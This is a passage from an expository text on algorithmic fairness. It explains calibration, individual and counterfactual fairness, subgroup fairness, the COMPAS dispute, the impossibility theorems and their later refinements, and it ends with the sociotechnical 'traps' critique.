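Robert Linn described predictive parity in the 1970s, and the developer of COMPAS relied on it when answering ProPublica, which had compared error rates. Chouldechova checked both claims on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity when the cutoff for "high risk" was 4 or more on its ten-point scale, but its error rates were unequal at every cutoff. A score cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates when its predictions are imperfect and base rates differ between groups.

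Calibration within groups applies to the score itself, before anybody picks a cutoff. If *S* is the score, then for every value *s*,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*.

Among people with a score of 0.7, 70% of those in A and 70% of those in B should have the outcome. Chouldechova's version leaves out the final "= *s*", so a COMPAS score of 7 must correspond to the same risk in both groups but need not be a probability. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* why this is a kind of fairness. If a 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for the other, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

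A calibrated score can fail predictive parity once somebody applies a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and 500 people in each group score above it. In group A, 400 of them score 0.9 and 100 score 0.6, so 420 (84%) have the outcome. In group B, 100 score 0.9 and 400 score 0.6, so only 330 (66%) do. A given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in both groups, but being selected is stronger evidence of the outcome for people in A.

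Calibration also permits crude discrimination. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, note that a predictor can give every member of a group the group's average and still be perfectly calibrated. In the hiring example, everyone in A would get 0.5 and everyone in B would get 0.2. A company that hired at 0.5 and above would reject everyone in B, including the 200 people who would have done well.

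Kleinberg and colleagues therefore consider two further conditions, which apply the idea behind equalized odds to scores. Balance for the positive class requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who don't have it. The crude score above fails both, because good and weak applicants alike average 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. Checking any of these conditions requires the same trustworthy outcome label as before.

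### Treating similar people similarly

Everything so far compares averages, so a model can pass while a particular applicant has a good complaint. *Fairness Through Awareness* instead compares people in pairs. Its condition, known as individual fairness, is

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

*M*(*x*) gives the probability of each outcome for person *x*. *D* measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and *d*, the similarity measure, is how different the two people are for the task. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of getting the job, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

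A sharp cutoff breaks this rule, because it gives someone just above the line a 100% chance and someone just below it no chance. A fair system would need something like a lottery near the line. The company can choose whatever policy serves it best within these limits, and finding that policy is a standard optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

The hard part is defining *d*, the measure of how different two people are. Dwork and her co-authors expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They admitted that justifying the assumption that such a measure would be available was among the most challenging parts of their framework. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two applicants with a year of experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's.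 An employer may never have thought about how far apart they are, or whether either is closer to a third applicant. With 1,000 applicants, there are 499,500 pairs to compare. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) warns that for large populations even writing down a suitable measure could be infeasible.

The political argument about fairness can also reappear in the choice of *d*. Dwork and her co-authors discuss a view of affirmative action on which test scores understate the potential of people who had fewer opportunities. Someone with this view would count the strongest students from a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest students elsewhere, even if their scores are lower. An opponent would go by the scores. Both could then satisfy the formula while admitting different people. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso,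 Naccarella et al., 2026) connects this to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that "treat like cases alike" is empty until somebody says which likenesses matter.

Researchers have tried to learn *d* from people's judgements instead of writing it down. In the latest attempt here, *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) call the missing measure the bottleneck that has kept individual fairness from wide use. In their method, experts answer questions such as "is X-ray *i* more similar to *j* or to *k*?", which are easier than "how similar are *i* and *j*?" The method allows for mistakes by assuming that experts answer more reliably when the difference between the two distances is larger. An algorithm makes a first estimate of the distances, then adjusts it step by step to fit the answers better. Olson and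 colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true measure as the number of people and steps grows.

The proof assumes that a true measure exists and is a Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly ordinary straight-line distance after stretching and combining the recorded features. It also assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible questions. For 100 people there are about 970,000 ordered triples, so even 1% would mean nearly 10,000 answers.

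This seems promising for chest X-rays, where doctors can often agree on what evidence of pneumonia looks like. It helps much less with hiring or lending, where people disagree about which differences should count. The algorithm can recover the measure implicit in a panel's answers, but somebody still has to choose the panel. If its members share a prejudice, the algorithm will learn the prejudice too.

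### Changing one fact about a person

Hardt and colleagues used two imaginary cases to show a limit of all the group measures above. In one, the best predictor uses something like the language a person speaks at home, which reveals their group but has no other bearing on the outcome. In the other, it uses something like wealth, which directly affects whether people repay and happens to differ between groups. The first looks like profiling and the second doesn't, but the statistics relating group, score and outcome are identical, so no test that uses only those three things can distinguish the cases. Hardt and colleagues concluded that neither passing nor failing such a test proves whether a model is fair.

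To distinguish the cases, one needs to know what causes what. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

P(*Ŷ*(*G*←A) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ*(*G*←B) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = A).

*X* is everything else on record about the person, and *Ŷ*(*G*←B) is the decision after setting their group to B in a causal model. The same must hold for every possible decision and every group.

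Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. People of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a version with invented numbers, a driver's liking for red cars equals her aggressiveness, plus 1 if she belongs to that race. A driver of that race with a liking of 3 must have an aggressiveness of 2. If her race is changed in the model and her aggressiveness stays at 2, her liking for red cars falls to 2, so an insurer that charges by car colour would charge her less. Its pricing is unfair by this definition, even though the insurer never looks at race. An insurer that charged by aggressiveness would meet the definition, but it would have to know her race to work out her aggressiveness from her car.

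This test is easy to misstate. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only the things that race does not affect, but *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the test as changing race or gender while all other attributes remain constant. Under that description, the driver keeps her red car, the price stays the same, and the insurer who charges by colour passes. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out more generally that nobody can apply the definition without first choosing which imaginary worlds to compare.

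Kusner and colleagues' definition needs a causal model supplied from outside, which is a lot to ask for. They tested the definition on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex affected entrance-exam scores, earlier grades and law-school grades, so they could not use any of the recorded scores directly. One of their models instead estimated a hidden quantity, "knowledge", and the other used the part of each earlier score that race and sex did not explain. The loss of accuracy was modest. The typical prediction error was 0.929 for the first model and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables.

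But when Kusner and colleagues tested whether ordinary models were counterfactually unfair, they generated the imaginary students from their own "knowledge" model, so the result is only as reliable as that model. They acknowledge that infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same data, and that in general even experiments on every variable could not determine which set is right. They suggest requiring approximate fairness under several rival models at once, which helps if one of them is roughly correct.

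### Groups within groups

The choice of groups also matters, because a model can meet a fairness definition for race and for gender separately and still exclude people with a particular combination of the two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the model selects half of each race and half of each gender, so it satisfies demographic parity for both, but it selects no Black women. Mitchell and colleagues cite a legal counterpart, made famous by the scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, in which Black women lost employment cases because they could not show discrimination against women in general or against Black people in general.

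Subgroup fairness extends a group measure to every subgroup in a large specified collection, such as all combinations of race, gender and age band. The collection can't include every possible set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population and require the result to stay below a limit. This avoids false alarms from tiny samples, but it also means that a gap of 50 percentage points for a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population counts as only 0.005.

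Multicalibration, from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, does the same for calibration. If a simple rule on the recorded data could pick out the qualified members of B, the predictor can no longer just give them the group's average score. Unlike equalized odds, multicalibration causes essentially no loss of accuracy. In both approaches, somebody still has to specify the collection of subgroups. Unfairness to subgroups also occurs in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments in which common methods for making models fair often succeeded on single attributes but failed substantially on combinations of them.

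### What people still have to supply

Mitchell and colleagues list basic inputs that the formulas don't mention: the goal of the decision, the people subject to it and the available options. A bail model can have equal error rates among people under arrest even if the police arrested many of them unfairly. It can also distribute detention evenly even though text-message reminders or help with childcare would have brought more people to court. The usual measures also count every mistake of the same kind as equally bad, although being denied a loan for education probably does more harm than being denied one for a holiday.

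Recent work suggests that researchers mostly use the least demanding definitions. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, classified 95 software engineering studies. Of these, 56 addressed group fairness, 36 individual fairness and only two causal fairness. Measures based on error rates or selection rates each appeared in about 25 studies, and counterfactual fairness in two. No single measure of individual fairness stood out. The search covered papers that mention both "software" and "fairness", so the proportions may differ in machine-learning theory, but Grazioso and colleagues (2026) also describe group fairness as dominant. They attribute this partly to its being easier to compute and partly to its resemblance to indirect discrimination law, which also compares how a rule affects different groups.

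The group measures also have gaps. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* points out that neither they nor counterfactual fairness can be applied directly when records of people's race or gender are incomplete. Cleary turned to class photographs in 1966 because of this problem. Grazioso and colleagues criticize reducing everything to two categories. If a hospital sorts patients into several levels of urgency, for example, an auditor who compares "most urgent" with "everything else" can miss a disparity among the rest. Grazioso and colleagues extend the measures to many groups and many outcomes, except for equal opportunity, which depends on there being one favourable outcome.

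The law has not settled on a definition either. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases, starting in December 2027 for many of these systems. According to Grazioso and colleagues, the Act does not specify how to measure bias, and leaves the choice to providers, standards bodies and the interpretation of discrimination law. Until standards bodies or interpretations of discrimination law narrow the choice, a company with the hiring figures above could report that it passes equal opportunity and predictive parity, and leave out the other two definitions.

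## The impossibility theorems

The company would have faced the same choice even with a better-designed model. As long as half of group A's applicants and a fifth of group B's would do the job well, no model that hires anyone can meet all four definitions. Several groups of researchers proved results like this within a few months of each other in 2016. They were responding to a dispute between a news organization and a software company in which both sides' calculations were correct.

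### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained two years of COMPAS scores for 18,610 people from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as "higher risk", then searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. The counts below come from its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

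| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: rearrested within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: rated low risk, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value: rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

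ProPublica objected to the error rates. Among people whom the police did not rearrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe responded by pointing to the bottom row, which shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally good evidence of rearrest for both races. The tool therefore had predictive parity, and the company called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different scores. It also argued that the error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. This argument has some merit, since a judge sees a defendant's score without yet knowing whether the police will rearrest that person.

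ProPublica replied that a defendant wrongly rated as a future criminal would see the tool differently. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. Northpointe had also accused the reporters of ignoring base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denies this. The reporters' regression had compared people with the same criminal history, age, gender and later rearrest record, and Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score. Chouldechova ran a similar check on people who were not rearrested. The odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

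The two kinds of percentage are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so in its own reply. Of the Black defendants who were not rearrested, 45% had been rated higher risk, but the reply says that 45% of Black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified. Of the Black defendants rated higher risk, 37% were not rearrested, compared with 41% of the white defendants rated higher risk, so by this measure COMPAS was wrong slightly more often about white defendants.

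ProPublica's data also included too many people with a new arrest, which raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting this lowers the positive predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who were not rearrested and the second only from people who were. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than it affects the figure Northpointe relied on, that about 60% of the people rated higher risk were rearrested.

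### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova explained the dispute with one equation. Suppose a tool rates *N* people, a share *p* of whom have the outcome. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the positive predictive value. The tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) people and wrongly flags *N*(1 − *p*)FPR. Since PPV is the correct share of all flags, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one:

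(1 − *p*)FPR ÷ [*p*(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Rearranging gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, everything on the right is equal except *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of the outcome. In the hiring example, PPV is 60% and FNR is 40% in both groups. The odds of being a good applicant are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rates are

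- A: 1 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 40%
- B: 0.25 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 10%.

The fourfold difference in the odds leads to a fourfold difference in how often weak applicants get a job. The only way to avoid this while still flagging some people correctly is to never flag anyone wrongly, which makes PPV 100% and the false positive rate zero, whatever the base rates.

Northpointe was therefore right that equal predictive value and unequal base rates lead to unequal errors, but the errors were more unequal than those conditions required. The odds of rearrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. With equal PPV and equal FNR, the false positive rate would also have been 1.63 times as high, but it was 1.91 times as high. COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested (72%, against 52% of white defendants), which raised the ratio. Its slightly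 higher PPV for Black defendants offset only part of this increase.

The gap matters if a rating affects punishment. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical rule that gives people with a high-risk rating a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences differ by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating added a year, the Broward figures would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend received sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts.

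A designer can equalize any two of PPV, FPR and FNR and let the third differ. Keeping PPV equal can be very wasteful. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 10% without changing its PPV, the hiring company would have to hire 125 people from A instead of 500, including only 75 of the group's 500 good applicants. In Broward, bringing the Black false positive rate down to the white level the same way would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested.

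Chouldechova thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each race. When she tried this on the Broward data and made the errors equally common, PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The drawback is that two people with the same score can get different ratings because of their race.

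### The theorem for scores

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ProPublica that he had first hoped to fix COMPAS. After working through the data, he and his co-authors proved that it could not be fixed.

Kleinberg and colleagues studied the score before anyone applies a cutoff, and required calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Under perfect prediction, everyone who has the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. With equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as their score also meets all three conditions, although a judge could not use that score to tell who is riskier.

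The proof needs only averages. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and let *y* be the average score of those who have the outcome and *x* the average score of those who do not. Calibration means that 100 people with a score of 0.7 include 70 who have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 70. Adding up over all scores, the group's total score must equal *Np*, the number of people with the outcome:

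*N*(1 − *p*)*x* + *Npy* = *Np*, so *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. In the hiring example, *x* = 1 − *y* for group A and *x* = 0.25(1 − *y*) for group B. Both equations hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If good applicants average 0.6 in both groups, weak applicants must average 0.4 in A and 0.1 in B. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

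The proof holds however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the designer knows the true risk for every combination of recorded features, so more data about the same features would not help. They point out that the result also applies to human decision-makers. Replacing COMPAS with a judge who estimates risks in her head would not remove the conflict, though it would make the conflict harder to measure.

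Darlington had already found the same two exceptions in 1971 for Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions of a fair test. The 2016 theorem concerns different conditions, but a psychologist who knew Darlington's work might have anticipated its general form.

Later work has extended the conflict to demographic parity. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can meet at most one of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) finds similar conflicts between fairness definitions based on how much people benefit, and compares these conflicts with Arrow's theorem on combining people's preferences.

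### Putting a number on the conflict

The 2016 theorems rule out perfect fairness by these standards but don't establish how much unfairness must remain. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) calculate that amount in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They assume that the score is globally calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of all people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. Such a score may still be too high for one group and too low for the other.

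Their formula adds up two kinds of gap. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. Each gap gets a weight: the share of the whole population it concerns, multiplied by each group's share of those people. Then

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = MSE × [P(*G* = A | *Y* = 1) − P(*G* = A | *Y* = 0)].

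MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (*Y* − score)². The term in brackets is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. This difference is zero when base rates are equal.

The hiring model outputs only yes or no, but we can turn its decisions into a globally calibrated score by giving each applicant the overall success rate in their category, selected or rejected. Of the 700 selected applicants, 420 are good, so each gets 0.6. Of the 1,300 rejected applicants, 280 are good, so each gets about 0.215.

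| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of good applicants | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Average score of weak applicants | 0.369 | 0.254 | 0.115 | 0.154 | 0.018 |
| Success rate among those selected | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Success rate among those rejected | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.154 | 0.046 |

The total is 0.018 + 0.046 = 0.064. The other side of the equation is the mean squared error, 0.194, multiplied by the difference between group A's share of the good applicants (71%) and its share of the weak ones (38%). That difference is 0.330, and 0.194 × 0.330 is also 0.064. The applicants the company rejected account for 0.046 of the total, or nearly three-quarters. Among them, 40% of those in A would have done the job well, compared with only 10% of those in B. Neither equal opportunity nor predictive parity measures this gap.

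The proof uses covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. The covariance between group and outcome equals miscalibration plus the covariance between group and score. The covariance between group and score equals imbalance plus a part that comes from the difference in outcomes between groups. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that miscalibration plus imbalance equals the part of the group difference in outcomes that the score does not capture. For a yes-or-no outcome, this part is the right-hand side of the formula.

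If both kinds of unfairness are zero, either the error is zero or the base rates are equal, which restates the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. The formula also implies that, for a given population, a more accurate score leaves less total unfairness to distribute, so fairness and accuracy are not always in competition, contrary to a common belief. Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model on the COMPAS data and found that the error and the total unfairness both fell as they added features. When they applied standard fairness software, including IBM's AI Fairness 360, reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew.

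However, this total is a poor measure of harm. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a score could disadvantage one group in two ways and still have a total of zero. The weights also make a large gap count for little if it affects few people. The values 0.046 and 0.018 don't show that the company's miscalibration hurts people more than its imbalance, because the formula doesn't measure the effect of either on them.

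The conflict also depends on the outcome being yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample with a continuous outcome, such as the share of a loan that someone repays. Suppose every share from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the lender can tell only whether a borrower will repay more than half. The lender predicts 75% for those who will and 25% for the rest. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half, repayment doesn't depend on group. The predictions are then calibrated in both groups, and people who repay the same share get the same prediction, even though the predictions are imperfect and A repays more on average. Real data would rarely fit these assumptions. The conflict returns if the mix of groups changes steadily in one direction as the outcome rises, and if the average prediction never changes faster than the outcome itself.

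### Settling for nearly fair

One objection is that courts don't need exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this and proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the base rates are nearly equal. But "nearly" can be much looser in the conclusion than in the conditions, so base rates of 51% and 39% might count as nearly equal. Bell, Bynum, Drushchak and colleagues (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models satisfy supposedly incompatible criteria once the requirements are slightly relaxed. They conclude that fairness by several measures at once is much more achievable than researchers had believed.

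The Broward figures show how this can happen. Suppose the false negative rate for Black defendants were the same as for white defendants, 48%. By Chouldechova's equation, the Black false positive rate then depends on how much PPV may differ:

| PPV for Black defendants | Difference from white PPV | Black false positive rate | Difference from white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0 points | 38% | 15 points |
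| 64% | 5 points | 31% | 8 points |
| 69% | 10 points | 25% | 1 point |

Chouldechova noted in 2017 that even small tolerances leave a designer many options. But ten points may not be a small tolerance. A judge who knew that a rating meant a 69% chance of rearrest for one race and 59% for the other would have a reason to treat the same rating differently, which calibration was supposed to prevent. Designers also have fewer options when base rates are further apart. If the hiring company could find a model for group A with B's error rates, PPV would be 86% in A and 60% in B.

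*The Pokémon Theorem* contains a more precise limit for scores. It considers a calibrated score that passes the *m* most informative tests of whether errors are equal. On average, the difference between this score and the actual outcome (0 or 1) is at most

1 ÷ (√(*m* + 1) × |*p*₁ − *p*₂|),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the base rates. So a score that passes enough tests must be close to perfect. "Enough" is a lot, though. The average difference for a calibrated score can never exceed 0.5 anyway, so with base rates 30 points apart, as in the hiring example, the bound has no force until the score passes 44 tests. With the Broward base rates it takes about 275. An auditor who checks three or four measures is nowhere near this limit.

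The paper's better-known result is that no finite set of such tests can certify fairness, even when base rates are equal. Each test compares an average between two groups, and any finite number of averages can match while the groups still differ in some other way. The result is correct but uses a very demanding idea of fairness. Two groups of applicants who differed only in their taste in music would fail some test if the data recorded their tastes, and few people would call that difference unfair.

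Limits remain even when people agree on a single measure. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that if some cases are inherently hard to predict, equalizing error rates reduces accuracy. If the best possible rule is wrong about 20% of group B and 5% of group A, equal error rates must be at least 20%, so A loses accuracy and B gains nothing. Than also argues that limited data creates disparities by itself, because small groups supply few examples. That is plausible, but the paper's main bound supports it only weakly. In the worst case, the expected ratio between the groups' error rates, with a floor on the denominator, is at least one-quarter, and a ratio of 1, which would mean equal error rates, satisfies that bound.

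### Separating the score from the decision

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the score to be calibrated within each group and the decision to have equal error rates across groups. The decision-maker applies one cutoff to everybody and has no reason to look at group membership, because a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group.

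Suppose the company in the hiring example gets a better model for group A, which selects the same 300 good applicants but only 50 weak ones. Its selections from B stay the same, at 120 good and 80 weak. Now 60% of good applicants and 10% of weak applicants are selected in each group. Suppose also that each person's score is the success rate among people in their group who got the same result, selected or not. In A, selected applicants score 0.86 and the rest score 0.31. In B, the scores are 0.60 and 0.10. The score is calibrated in both groups, and an employer who hires everyone above 0.5 has the same false positive and false negative rates in both.

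This result is consistent with the 2016 theorems because the score is not balanced (good applicants average 0.64 in A and 0.40 in B) and the decisions do not have predictive parity. The result also requires a model that is good enough in each group. With the company's original model for A, the only way to match error rates would be to select 320 of B's 800 weak applicants along with the 120 good ones. A calibrated score for these 440 people would be 0.27, so an employer with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject them all.

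### Changing what people do

These results all take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) lets them change. In its model, people decide whether to obey a rule based partly on what will happen if an algorithm flags them. An institution can therefore influence base rates by changing the stakes, such as the size of a fine or benefit.

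In their method, the institution first equalizes error rates, by lottery where necessary, as Hardt and his co-authors proposed. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until the same share of each group breaks the rule. Equal base rates and equal error rates make PPV equal too, which removes the conflict.

Suppose a tax agency's algorithm flags 70% of cheats and 20% of honest taxpayers, and everyone it flags pays a fine. Being honest lowers the chance of a fine by 50 percentage points, so a $100 fine creates a $50 incentive to comply. In group A, people's costs of complying are spread evenly between $0 and $100, so half the group complies. In group B, they are spread evenly between $0 and $200, perhaps because their paperwork is more complicated, so only a quarter complies. To bring B up to half, the agency has to raise the fine for that group to $200. An honest member of B whom the algorithm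 flags by mistake then pays twice as much as an honest member of A flagged by mistake.

Penn and Patty acknowledge this drawback. They add equal stakes and a condition on incentives to the properties one might want from a fair system, and prove that a system cannot always satisfy both together with error-rate balance and predictive parity, although in many circumstances it can. They also note that income-scaled fines and means-tested benefits already attach different consequences to the same decision, which makes their proposal less strange, at least for groups defined by income. But a court that imposed longer sentences on one race for the same risk rating would be openly treating that race more harshly, which critics accused COMPAS of doing by accident.

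The method also works only where people can change the outcome by responding to incentives. That condition fits tax compliance fairly well but rearrest less well, because an arrest depends partly on where the police patrol. The agency would also need to know how burdensome compliance is for each group.

### Does fairness require all of these criteria?

A proof that two criteria cannot both be satisfied shows that fairness is impossible only if fairness requires both. The philosopher Brian Hedden made this argument in 2021 with a case about coins. Each person has a coin with a known bias and happens to be in one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts whether each person's coin will land heads using only the coin's bias, and nobody could make a better prediction.

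Suppose that in room A, 80 people have coins that land heads 75% of the time and 20 have coins that land heads 25% of the time, and in room B the numbers are reversed. The algorithm predicts heads for the 75% coins. On average, 35 coins in room A land tails, and the algorithm predicted heads for 20 of them, a false positive rate of 57%. In room B, the rate is 5 out of 65, or 8%. The algorithm treats every coin correctly but still has very unequal error rates. With a wider variety of coins, it would also fail predictive parity. Hedden concluded that, of the main statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

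This is a good argument against treating equal error rates as part of what fairness means. It is less useful for judging COMPAS, because the example leaves out most of what people argue about. No one is responsible for the coins, their biases are known exactly, and no one is jailed over the result of a flip. A defendant's risk of rearrest may result from bad schools or heavy policing, and a risk score only estimates that risk.

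Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, gives up predictive parity instead. She argued in 2020 that it is about what a judge should believe after seeing a score, while fairness is usually about how people are treated. She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and regards a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. In the Broward data, COMPAS wrongly flagged three Black defendants for every two it wrongly cleared, but about three white defendants for every four it wrongly cleared.

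Hedden and Hellman can each avoid the conflict by keeping a different one of the conflicting fairness criteria. Their disagreement is much like the one between Northpointe and ProPublica, and further theorems about error rates are unlikely to settle it.

### What the proofs settle

The theorems do well on the second of the three tests, whether the formalism revealed something new. Northpointe and ProPublica had been arguing as if one of them had to be mistaken, and Kleinberg had expected to find a technical fix. The proofs showed that neither better data about the same features nor a cleverer algorithm could give both sides what they wanted. Darlington's earlier result makes this less of a discovery than it seemed in 2016, but he had no equation for exactly how much of one kind of fairness a designer must give up for another.

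The proofs establish only that particular measures must conflict when somebody uses an imperfect score on groups with different base rates, not that bias is mathematically inevitable, as ProPublica's headline put it. A county can stop using the score, or use it for something else. Chouldechova mentions a federal tool meant to reduce risk, where a high score may lead to help instead of a penalty, so a false positive does much less damage. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, would escape the conflict by changing the institutions and policies around the algorithm.

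The base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people who count as not having reoffended may have done so without being caught. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, the measured base rates will differ even when people in both groups offend equally often. The equations still hold for arrests, but the conflict then comes from policing, and an official who attributes it to differences between the groups will look for the wrong remedy.

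Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way to resolve the conflict. Penn and Patty compare the problem to asking a statistician whether a false positive or a false negative is worse, a question nobody can answer without knowing how each affects people. *The Pokémon Theorem* suggests that courts may have most reason to care about error rates and employers about selection rates, but its mathematics does not establish this. Whoever buys the tool, sets the cutoff or writes the law makes the choice, though perhaps not deliberately. When ProPublica asked Broward County about its own findings and the new research, officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

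## The conceptual critique: what the formal models left out

The impossibility theorems define fairness as a property of a score or a yes-or-no output, and they leave out the judge. But in most American courts a pretrial risk score is only a recommendation, which the judge can follow, adjust or ignore. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that omissions like this occur throughout the field.

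Computer scientists learn early to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. This habit, called abstraction, makes software easy to reuse. Selbst and colleagues, who had worked on fairness themselves, think it fails here because fairness is a property of a court or a labour market, not of a tool used inside one. They describe five "traps" that follow from forgetting this.

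### The five traps

The missing judge is an example of the framing trap, in which researchers draw the boundary of their model around the data and the algorithm but make promises about outcomes that also depend on people outside it. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of harmless defendants in each of two groups, and judges then release half of the wrongly flagged defendants in the first group but only a tenth in the second. The courts detain 10% of harmless defendants in the first group and 18% in the second, although the tool's false positive rates are equal. Selbst and colleagues propose what the sociologist John Law called "heterogeneous engineering", designing the human and technical parts of a system together. Since nobody can include everything, they ask for a boundary that includes at least one social element, such as how judges respond to scores, and for a clear statement of what the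 fairness guarantee covers.

Programmers also prize code that works anywhere, and this leads to the portability trap. Some fairness researchers have written "wrappers" meant to make any classifier fair. But false positives matter much more in court than in résumé screening, so a wrapper that equalizes the right errors for a court may equalize the wrong ones for an employer. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich found a similar problem with French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. Their engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. Selbst and colleagues want developers to write down the intended setting and uses, and to assume that code labeled "fair" may need changes before anyone uses it elsewhere.

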